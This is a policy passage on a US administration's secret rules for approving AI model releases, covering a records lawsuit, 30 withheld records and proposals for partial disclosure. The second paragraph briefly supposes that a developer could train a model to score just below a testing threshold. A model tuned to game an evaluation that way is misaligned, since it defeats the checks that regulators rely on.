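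Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products without oversight from Congress, the public or outside technical experts. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement about the request in September, but the administration then refused to hand over key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, and withheld every page. The government's grounds included an exemption for classified information.

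There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A description of a security flaw would help attackers, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to the names of the professions consulted, the benefits and harms that officials considered, or the procedure for appealing. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies give regulators their full safety documents and publish a version with the sensitive parts removed. The government could do the same with its own decisions and let a congressional committee read the removed parts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and to let companies challenge a restriction in court.

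For now, the officials and the companies they deal with know the most about how the decisions were made. A company that thinks the officials misread the evidence has a reason to keep quiet, because it will need their goodwill for its next release.
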